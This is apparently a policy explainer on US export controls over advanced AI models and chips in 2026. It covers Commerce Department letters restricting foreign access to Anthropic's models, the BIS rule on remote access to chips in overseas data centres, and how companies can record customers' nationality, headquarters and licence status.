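Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued for another two weeks. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile (Fortune, 2026). According to the same people, officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had resolved the government's security concerns.

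Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick called them "trusted partners" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

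For the listed organisations, an employee's citizenship no longer affected whether Anthropic needed a licence. Anthropic had to know whether a customer was on the list and whether the person using the customer's account worked there. An employer can confirm who works for it much more easily than an AI company can. A contractor's citizenship might still have mattered, since the quoted exemption covers only employees.

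This approach suited Mythos 5, which Anthropic had always supplied to selected partners. It would have been much harder to use for Fable 5, because many people subscribed as individuals, with no organisation to vouch for them. Outsiders also could not check who was on the list. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that it was unclear which companies the government had selected.

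As a result, a French engineer at a listed company could use the version with fewer safeguards, while an American in Ohio could not use the safer version, even though no letter had required a licence for her. Reddie sees the episode as part of a wider move from controlling AI models to deciding who may use them and for what. He warns that this makes private companies the gatekeepers.

### The withdrawal of 30 June

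Lutnick's third letter, addressed to Brown, ended the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

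The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

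The classifier checks what someone asks, so it treats Americans and foreigners the same way. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. These measures give the company a record of how people use the model but do not show anyone's citizenship. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement describes a review of the model and does not mention its users.

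On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while the company discussed wider access with the government. The licence status of Mythos 5 had changed twice within three weeks for a foreign employee of a listed organisation, even though the person, the employer and the model's location had stayed the same.

| From | Licence needed for Mythos 5 | Licence needed for Fable 5 | Customers with access |
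| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | No | No | Selected partners for Mythos 5, the public for Fable 5 |
| 12 June | For all foreign persons and all destinations abroad | For all foreign persons and all destinations abroad | None |
| 26 June | As before, except for listed organisations and their foreign employees | As before | Listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only, as Anthropic restored their access |
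| 30 June | No | No | The public for Fable 5 from 1 July, approved organisations for Mythos 5 |

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality. Such controls could be useful if BIS sends a similar letter, but in this case Anthropic restored access to its models by satisfying the government about their safeguards.

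### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while both models were still offline. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), contains twelve questions. The members asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, whether other available models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before identifying an emerging technology to control.

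Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. He defended the lack of an interagency review by distinguishing is-informed letters from licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. This addresses the first of Lutnick's legal grounds. In S&P Global's report of his answer, Kessler did not explain whether the second ground, the power over emerging technologies, required its own process.

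Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns before the letter. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, he said that was CAISI's job. His testimony is compatible with the unnamed sources' account, since a call could have prompted the evaluation, but officials would then have had less than a day to complete it.

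Members also asked what would happen to the next company. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for companies to show new models to the government before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary system. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

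On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. In the same letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they asked how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk". That would require assessing employees individually, whereas the criterion had been citizenship in the first letter and employer in the second.

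## What must data centres find out about the companies that rent their chips?

Since 19 November 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect, companies that supply advanced chips to data centres abroad, or run those data centres, have had to know where the customers who rent the chips are headquartered. They may also need to know who owns those customers, what the customers run on the chips and whether they share their access with anyone else. The rule applies regardless of the citizenship of the people who use the chips.

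Before BIS's interim final rule on remote access, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip could generally rent one legally in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Singapore-based Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China itself, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Such diversion was already illegal. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning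 it.

BIS may take a harsher view of rentals that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster write that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.

### Which chips and which data centres

The main provision, section 744.24(a)(1), requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its head office in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

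According to Morrison Foerster, the provision covers advanced AI chips (control-list entry 3A090, except for its paragraph on high-bandwidth memory), computers that contain them (4A090), and related software and technology. It also covers products that contain these chips but that BIS lists mainly for another reason, such as encryption. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if US content makes up a small enough share of its value. This provision has no such minimum, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by building a US chip into a foreign server.

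BIS puts "knowledge" in quotation marks, as it does with terms the EAR define, so the word should include awareness of a high probability here too. The test is what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. A supplier that sells 5,000 chips to an operator whose only announced customer is a Chinese cloud company can hardly claim ignorance. If the operator has hundreds of ordinary customers, the supplier may not know, and the rule's due diligence requirement matters more because the supplier has to ask.

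The provision covers data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A chip that has never left the United States has gone through none of these. A Beijing company that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to be outside this provision, although the Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals if Congress passes it.

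The rule is also much broader than the May 2025 policy statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which required a licence only if the supplier knew that a model would serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. Under section 744.24, the location of the customer's head office and the amount of computing power are enough to require a licence. BIS says it wants to prevent covered companies from running advanced models as well as training them.

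### How BIS measures a significant volume

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates from a chip's operations per second and the bit length of the numbers it works with. The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, also used TPP. Published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers and set quotas for the middle one. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790,000,000 TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, the new threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is more than most start-ups rent, but far fewer than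 companies use to train the most capable models. Newer chips are more powerful, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rent 400 high-end chips to a Chinese company would exceed it only if they are linked. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves covered customers.

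A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. This would not help much with training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked. It could work better for running a finished model, since each site can answer users' requests independently.

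Operators also need to decide how to count several covered customers at the same site. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its explanation to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 high-end chips each would exceed the threshold together but not separately, so a cautious operator would add up their chips.

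### Head offices, owners and uses

The headquarters test covers many countries besides China. Perkins Coie listed 22 countries in Country Group D:5 in January 2025, including Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. To apply the test, the operator has to trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent, not just check the customer's own address.

Some companies may have more than one ultimate parent. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, companies have asked since the test first appeared in 2023 whether "ultimate parent company" can refer to several firms, and BIS did not answer in its May 2026 guidance. Suppose a Chinese company and an Emirati company each own half of a joint venture in Dubai. If both count as ultimate parents, the joint venture is covered. If only one can, the data centre operator has to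 work out which.

As well as applying the headquarters test, data centres must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A Shanghai fund's 20% stake in a Singapore company does not by itself trigger section 744.24, because it does not move the company's head office to China, but the data centre must still look for it. A large stake or a right to appoint directors could be a sign that the company is really run from China.

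The words "persons in" refer to where the owners are. Read literally, they cover a German investor living in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen living in Vancouver.

The provision covers indirect as well as direct access, so an operator cannot rent its chips to a local reseller and ignore who uses them. ABC News says the rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. This could be much harder than finding a direct customer's head office if the chips are rented through several companies.

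Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, do not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same national security threat. But the same chips that train a recommender system can train a language model, and a cloud provider often cannot see what its customers run. An operator that relies on this exemption would need some evidence of what the customer runs, such as permission to inspect the workload or a contract that limits the customer to recommendation work. The customer might still change what it runs without telling anyone.

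### Who needs a licence, and by when

The company that needs the licence depends on when the covered customer arrives.

| Situation | Who needs the licence | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier knows that the chips will serve covered customers above the threshold | The exporter, re-exporter or company transferring the chips within a country | Before the transaction |
| An existing data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | Before the change in use |
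| A data centre was already doing so before 19 November 2026 | The data centre | 17 February 2027 |

When a data centre takes on a covered customer after buying its chips, the new use counts as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. A company that buys an existing data centre therefore cannot rely on the first owner's answers about who would use it.

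Data centres that were already serving covered customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then, even if they have applied, must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would threaten their supply of new chips, and the wording does not directly mention fines. This would be serious for many operators, which need a regular supply of new chips to stay competitive.

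In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed its headquarters test for buying chips but told bona fide data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing theirs "until further notice". Some operators may therefore have expected more time.

BIS will review applications under the new provision case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent 1,000 chips than to buy them.

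### Chips for five more countries

BIS considers five countries a diversion risk: Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries or to transfer the chips within one of them. This requirement applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips, and even below 12,000,000 TPP. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

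The exemption for companies with a US head office or ultimate parent depends on reports, and the sources disagree about who must file them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exempt US companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster say that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor does. Morrison Foerster's account is more precise and fits how the EAR usually work, so a supplier should assume that it must file. It then needs a reliable record of each buyer's head office, even when no licence is necessary.

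The exemption does not remove the control on remote access. If a US cloud company's data centre in Thailand rents 2,000 high-end chips to a Chinese company for training a language model, section 744.24 still applies.

BIS also put pressure on governments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face US import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a worse status under US export controls. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List.

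### A Malaysian data centre with a Singapore customer

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 high-end chips. A company incorporated in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model. That company's ultimate parent has its head office in Shenzhen.

The customer's papers show a Singapore address, directors and bank account, but its parent in Shenzhen makes it a covered company. At the rate Perkins Coie used, 1,000 chips come to 15,800,000 TPP, which is above the threshold. The Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence before it provides the service. If it began renting out the chips in 2025, it has until 17 February 2027 to get one.

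If the operator orders new chips for this customer, its supplier needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the supplier knows who will use them. If the operator were instead the Malaysian subsidiary of a US company, the first reason might not apply, but the second still would.

The result changes if the customer rents only 500 chips (7,900,000 TPP) and no other covered customers or linked sites bring the total above the threshold. It also changes if the customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system. In both cases, the operator should keep records of the facts it relied on and watch for changes to them.

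The engineers' citizenship does not affect whether the operator needs a licence. Even if everyone who logs in is American or Singaporean, the operator still needs one because the customer's parent is in Shenzhen. Section 744.24 does not require a licence for an independent company with its head office and ultimate parent in Singapore, even if all its engineers are Chinese citizens. This holds however many chips the company rents, as long as it isn't passing the computing power to a covered company or working on behalf of one. If the engineers all log in from Shenzhen, the operator should find out why, because their location could suggest that a Chinese company is the real user.

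Collecting passports would therefore have given the operator the wrong answer in both cases. But a headquarters test is also weak, because a company can move its head office more easily than its engineers can change citizenship. The duty to investigate ownership and control may help operators notice when a company has moved only on paper.

### Conditions on selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already made remote users part of the licensing process for some chips that go to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export these chips to China and Macau, but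 it now decides case by case when the exporter meets certain conditions.

Some of these conditions protect US supply. For example, the total computing power of a chip model that goes to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what has gone to US customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test every shipment, although it can use a sample. Other conditions concern the people and companies that will use the chips over a network:

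- The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and give it to BIS. The procedures have to prevent remote access by military, military-intelligence and other prohibited users.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote end users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose head office or ultimate parent is there.
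- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither it nor its customers will transfer the weights of models trained on them to end users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it.
- The exporter must also verify that they will not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

Remote users belong on the list because of either their location or their parent company's headquarters. A German company's office in Shanghai is included because it is in China, and a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore is included because its parent is based there. A Chinese citizen who works for a Japanese company in Tokyo is not included. The condition on weights is unusual because the recipient must track who receives a model even after the customer has finished using the chips.

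A chip exporter rarely knows any of this first-hand, so the rule requires it to get the information from the recipient or another party that has it. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

Under the January rule, BIS still presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, even for these less powerful chips. A Beijing company could therefore be more likely to receive H200s in Beijing than at its subsidiary in Singapore, where US officials might find it easier to inspect the chips.

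### Early reactions and BIS's capacity

As of early December, the November rule has been in force for just over two weeks, so it is too early to tell whether Chinese companies have lost much computing power. Much of the early discussion has been about who wrote it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced the department to publish it.

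If McGuire is right, BIS did not want the rule it has to enforce and issue licences under. It has discretion in both tasks, so this could affect how strict the rule is in practice. A case-by-case policy allows officials to approve most applications or almost none.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's published figures give little idea of what such rules cost companies. For the January rule, the bureau expected 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that each form would take 29.7 minutes to submit. That estimate can hardly include the work of tracing a customer's ultimate parent or listing remote users in eight places. Operators abroad may also lose customers who do not want to disclose their owners, or turn away small Chinese customers to avoid monitoring the total.

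The best available figures on BIS's capacity come from a critic, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In a letter of 29 July 2026 published by the committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. It processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20% fewer than its annual average from 2019 to 2023. She cited BIS's annual reports and press coverage.

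If an application takes the average 62 days, a data centre would have to apply by 17 December 2026 to get an answer by 17 February 2027. It would then have four weeks from the start of the rule to investigate its customers and prepare the application. Applications that involve Chinese companies and large numbers of advanced chips may well take longer than the average, which also includes routine exports.

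The figures do not show that a lack of staff caused the delays. Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, but that figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many people had left BIS. She also cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was holding up applications to review large amounts of paperwork himself. If so, hiring more licensing officers would not solve the problem.

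Enforcement has also been slow. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported by ABC News, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, which would mean the delay was a policy choice rather than a result of limited capacity.

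BIS added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and the date of Warren's letter, after adding 465 entries in 2023. Warren cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies it had identified as security risks. Data centres that screen customers against the list may therefore miss companies that officials already consider dangerous.

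## How does a company record a customer's nationality and licence status?

A data centre that must know its customers' head offices, or an AI company that must know its users' citizenship, needs somewhere to keep those facts and a way to act on them when someone logs in. The EAR do not prescribe one procedure for this, but a workable system has to do roughly the following:

1. Collect facts about the customer, its owners and the people who will use the account.
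2. Verify the facts that matter.
3. Screen the names against government lists of restricted parties.
4. Classify the item, such as a chip or a model, under the EAR.
5. Decide whether this customer needs a licence for this item and this use.
6. Grant or refuse access.
7. Log the decision and the facts behind it.
8. Check again when the facts or the rules change.

A company classifies each product once but repeats most of the other steps for every customer, so it makes sense to classify first. If the only licence requirement for a product depends on where the customer has its head office, the company has no export-control reason to ask the customer's engineers for their passports.

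### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024, is the most detailed official specification of the first two steps. It would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to run a written "Customer Identification Program". The rule was separate from the EAR and did not cover licences. It was based on two executive orders, which President Trump issued in January 2021 and President Biden in October 2023, as National Law Review notes. Trump's order (13984) dealt with foreign hackers who rent US servers and move on before investigators can trace them. Biden's (14110) added foreign resellers and foreign customers who train large AI models.

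Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain at least

- the customer's full legal name or, for a company, every name it is known to have traded under
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose laws it exists, and the names of its beneficial owners
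- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses that the customer uses for access, with the date and time of each access.

The last item is a continuing log. The provider also had to identify each beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it.

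The list does not include nationality or national identification numbers. BIS left out the numbers because it thought that checking them would be too burdensome and wasn't necessary for verifying identity. A provider would only have had to determine whether its customers and their owners were "U.S. persons", a term that included anyone located in the United States, as it does in section 744.6 of the EAR. The French student in Boston would therefore have been a U.S. person under this proposal, but he was a foreign person under the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A company that had collected everything on the list would still not have known whom to exclude under the letter.

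The list would not have been enough for the November 2026 rule on data centres either, because a beneficial owner is an individual and the headquarters test concerns the parent company. For example, a Singapore subsidiary might belong to a Shenzhen company with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom owns 25%. The person in control may be a manager who lives in Singapore, so the customer could fill in every field truthfully without mentioning the Shenzhen parent.

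BIS let providers verify customers through documents, other methods or a combination, provided that they could form a "reasonable belief" about each customer's true identity. Proving citizenship is a separate problem. Providers also needed written procedures for failed checks, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use under closer monitoring, when to close the account, and how a legitimate customer could correct the problem.

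BIS's proposed rule would have exempted accounts owned only by US persons. But providers would have had to use due diligence on anyone who claimed to be a US person, so in practice they would have had to question everyone. In its explanation of the proposal, BIS describes the minimum fields as applying to all prospective customers, but the text of the rule requires them only from foreign ones.

This would have been a large change for some providers. When BIS asked for comments in 2021, commenters said that providers collected no uniform set of data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Some expected the scheme to fail because malicious customers would know how to get around identity checks. That objection is serious for a rule aimed at hackers, who may use stolen identities, but weaker for one aimed at large companies that rent thousands of chips, since they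 are harder to disguise and have more to lose.

### Resellers, training runs and exemptions

A foreign reseller rents computing power from a US provider and rents it out to others, so the provider may never deal with the final customer. The 2024 proposal required the provider to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification program, and to give BIS a copy of that program within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings had 30 days to end the relationship.

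Providers also had to certify their programs to BIS every year. The certification listed foreign resellers and gave the number of accounts held by foreign customers whom the provider had been unable to verify, along with the date it would close each account. BIS did not count US providers' foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

A separate duty concerned AI. A provider had to report to BIS within 15 days if it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have covered

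- the customer's identity, in much the same fields as above
- the estimated number of computational operations, and the start and end dates
- the customer's procedures for protecting the model's weights
- any security incident in the previous four years that had exposed its weights or source code.

BIS did not set a size for a "large" model and planned to publish technical conditions later. The duty to report could also begin partway through a project, if a provider agreed to train a modest model and then learned that the model would be more capable than planned.

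A provider could win an exemption from the identification duties by showing that it had a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. Cooperating with law enforcement and belonging to an industry consortium that shared threat data counted in its favour. BIS was thus willing to accept monitoring of what accounts do in place of records of who owns them. The exemption did not cover the reports on training runs.

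The proposal seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the specific mandate for the reseller duties and the training reports. His own 2021 order still supported customer identification, but there is no sign that BIS issued a final rule. In June 2026, FDD Action's coalition was still asking Congress to require US providers to adopt know-your-customer controls, which suggests that no rule already did so. Providers can use the proposal as a template but have no duty to follow it.

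### Screening against restricted-party lists

Most of the lists a US company needs to check are in the Consolidated Screening List, a free, searchable file of lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. A company normally screens the customer, its known owners and any intermediaries, and repeats the search as the lists change.

The effect of a match depends on the list. Someone on Commerce's Denied Persons List generally may not take part in any transaction subject to the EAR. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for the items its entry specifies, which are often all items subject to the EAR. BIS has not usually treated renting out a server as an export, so an Entity List match alone has not stopped US providers from renting computing power to a company. A match with Treasury's main sanctions list generally does stop them, because those sanctions cover services as well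 as goods. The record should therefore name the list, not just mark the customer as "restricted".

Many apparent matches with listed parties are also wrong. Thousands of people share common names, and a Chinese or Arabic name may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A search for exact spellings misses real matches, while a looser search returns false ones that someone has to sort out. That person should record what distinguished the customer from the listed party, such as a date of birth or company registration number, so that nobody has to repeat the work after the next search.

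The January 2026 rule requires chip recipients in China to have know-your-customer procedures that include screening against US prohibited lists, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026). The US exporter therefore depends on how carefully a Chinese distributor screens its own clients.

Recording only customers' names may soon be insufficient. BIS (2025) suspended a rule on affiliates that would cover companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Many of these companies are not on any list themselves, so checking names would miss them. A supplier that already records who owns its customers, and in what shares, could apply the rule as soon as it returned, without first having to ask customers for this information.

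### What a licence record holds

BIS's *Issuance of licenses* limits an export licence to the items, end uses and parties described in the application and any letters of explanation, and conditions on the licence can narrow it further. A company therefore can't tell from the licence document alone what it may do, and should store the application with it. The applicant must also tell the other parties, such as the end user, the licence's scope and the conditions that apply to them.

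BIS may approve only part of a company's licence request. An older version of the section on issuing licences, in Chan Robles' *Issuance of licenses*, describes a licence as having a number, a validation date and, where appropriate, an expiry date. Licences generally last four years.

Suppose that BIS again required a licence before foreign persons could use an AI model, as it did in June 2026, and that the model's developer obtained one for a bank in Toronto. The details here are invented, but the record might look like this:

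| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number and status | X000001, active |
| Licence holder | The US developer |
| Item | Use of the model over the internet, without its weights |
| Named party | The Toronto bank, for its own employees |
| Employees' countries under the EAR | Canada and France |
| End use | Finding security flaws in the bank's own software |
| Quantity | 200 users |
| Conditions | No access from outside Canada; the bank confirms each month who works there |
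| Expiry | 28 February 2031 |
| Reports due | List of users, to BIS by 31 January each year |

Quantity fits services less well than the other fields do. For chips it is the number of units, but for a service it could mean users, requests or hours of computing, so the application should define it.

For a licence exception, the record would name the exception instead of a licence number and include evidence that each condition is met. An entry of "no licence required" also needs a reason and a date, because that conclusion depends on the particular facts and the version of the rules applied.

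### From the record to an access rule

Software can compare this record with what the developer knows about each user. For the bank, the rule might be:

```
refuse  if a match with a restricted-party list is confirmed or unresolved
allow   if the user is in the US and is not a foreign person
allow   if the licence is active and has not expired, and
           the model, employer and end use match the licence, and
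           a foreign person's EAR country is Canada or France, and
           the user is in Canada, and
           the licence has room for this user, and
           no confirmation or report is overdue
refuse  in every other case, and send the case to a reviewer
```

For example, an employee of the bank might have been born an Iranian citizen and become a Canadian citizen in 2019. His entry should list both citizenships with the date of each, what evidence the developer saw and when, and the bank's latest confirmation that he works there. Under the rule, he can log in from Toronto because his more recent citizenship is Canadian, but he can't log in from Shanghai because of his location. If the form had recorded only one nationality and he had written "Iranian", he would have been refused access everywhere.

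An American colleague in the Toronto office also needs the licence because she is outside the United States, but the country test does not apply to her. A programmer who applied the test to everyone would lock her out, because the United States is not one of the licence's two countries.

The most important case is a blank citizenship field, which the rule treats as a reason to refuse. That is the safe choice for the developer, but on 12 June 2026 a rule like this would have refused nearly all of Anthropic's users because their citizenship data was missing, and better software could not have supplied it.

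The line about end use is the hardest to verify. A login shows an account and a location, but not whether the employee is testing the bank's software or somebody else's. The developer therefore has to rely on the bank's promise and whatever monitoring it does.

A company can change a rule like this much more easily if it stores facts separately from conclusions. When Commerce exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees on 26 June, a developer with such a system could have deleted the country test for those organisations and kept the employment test. If each account had contained only the word "blocked", somebody would have had to work out again why it was blocked.

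### Why the record goes out of date

A Chinese engineer in California who gets a green card stops being a foreign person under the EAR that day. Until the company updates her record, it may needlessly refuse her access or apply for a licence. She will probably report the change because it helps her. But if a Shenzhen group buys a Singapore customer, the customer becomes subject to the headquarters test and has a strong reason not to report the change. Companies will therefore tend to hear about errors that wrongly denied access, while errors that could lead to violations go uncorrected.

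Customers can also change their names. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reported that one of the two customers had changed its name after its Chinese parent was blacklisted. A search for the old name would miss a customer recorded only under the new one. The 2024 proposal partly addressed this by asking for former trading names. It also required providers to make customers report new beneficial owners and to recheck customer information periodically, though it set no interval.

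Some changes affect the licence as well as the customer file. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the answers in a licence application are continuing statements of fact. A company must promptly report any material change to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Once it has the licence, it must report such changes immediately unless an exception applies, even if it has already made some of the shipments. A company that buys the licence holder's business does not automatically receive the licence. BIS must approve the transfer, allows only one per licence, and requires the new holder to be subject to US jurisdiction.

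BIS may also suspend or revoke a licence without notice before it expires. The rules can change even when the customer's details do not. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed some licence exceptions and allowed a conditional 30-day grace period for certain shipments already in transit. A chip supplier's entry of "no licence required" for a customer in Malaysia could be correct on 18 November and wrong the next day.

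Some of these facts need checking more often than others. Location and licence status can change within hours, so the software should check them at each login and end open sessions when a licence ends. Daily screening takes little effort because software can do most of it. Checking ownership takes human effort, so a company might do it a few times a year for large customers and whenever it hears of a takeover. For citizenship, the company could ask users to report changes and to confirm their recorded citizenship when a document expires.

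### How long to keep the records

BIS's *Period of retention* requires companies to keep EAR records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export, transfer or diversion of the item, and the end of the transaction. If a supplier ships chips in 2027 and knows the buyer moved them to another country in 2031, it must keep the records until 2036.

For a subscription, a cautious company would count the five-year retention period from the customer's last access. If a customer signs up in January 2027 and last uses a controlled service in March 2030, the company would keep the evidence it collected at sign-up until March 2035. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to keep records for only two years after the account was last accessed or closed. Treasury's sanctions rules require ten years, so a single customer file may contain records with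 different deadlines.

Companies should also keep records of decisions about exports that never took place. Stony Brook University's *What records are required to be kept?*, a guide for its researchers, lists licence determinations and negotiations as records to keep "regardless of whether the export or re-export actually occurs". It also tells staff to store records so they can retrieve them for an audit.

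A company should add a dated entry when a customer's status changes instead of overwriting the old one. If it replaces "Chinese citizen, work visa" with "permanent resident" in an engineer's record, it can no longer show why it needed a licence for that engineer's access the year before. It may not need to keep a scan of every passport, because the 2024 proposal accepted either a copy or a description of the document. A description is less damaging if someone steals the file. Privacy law may also limit how much a company can keep.

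### Technology control plans for staff

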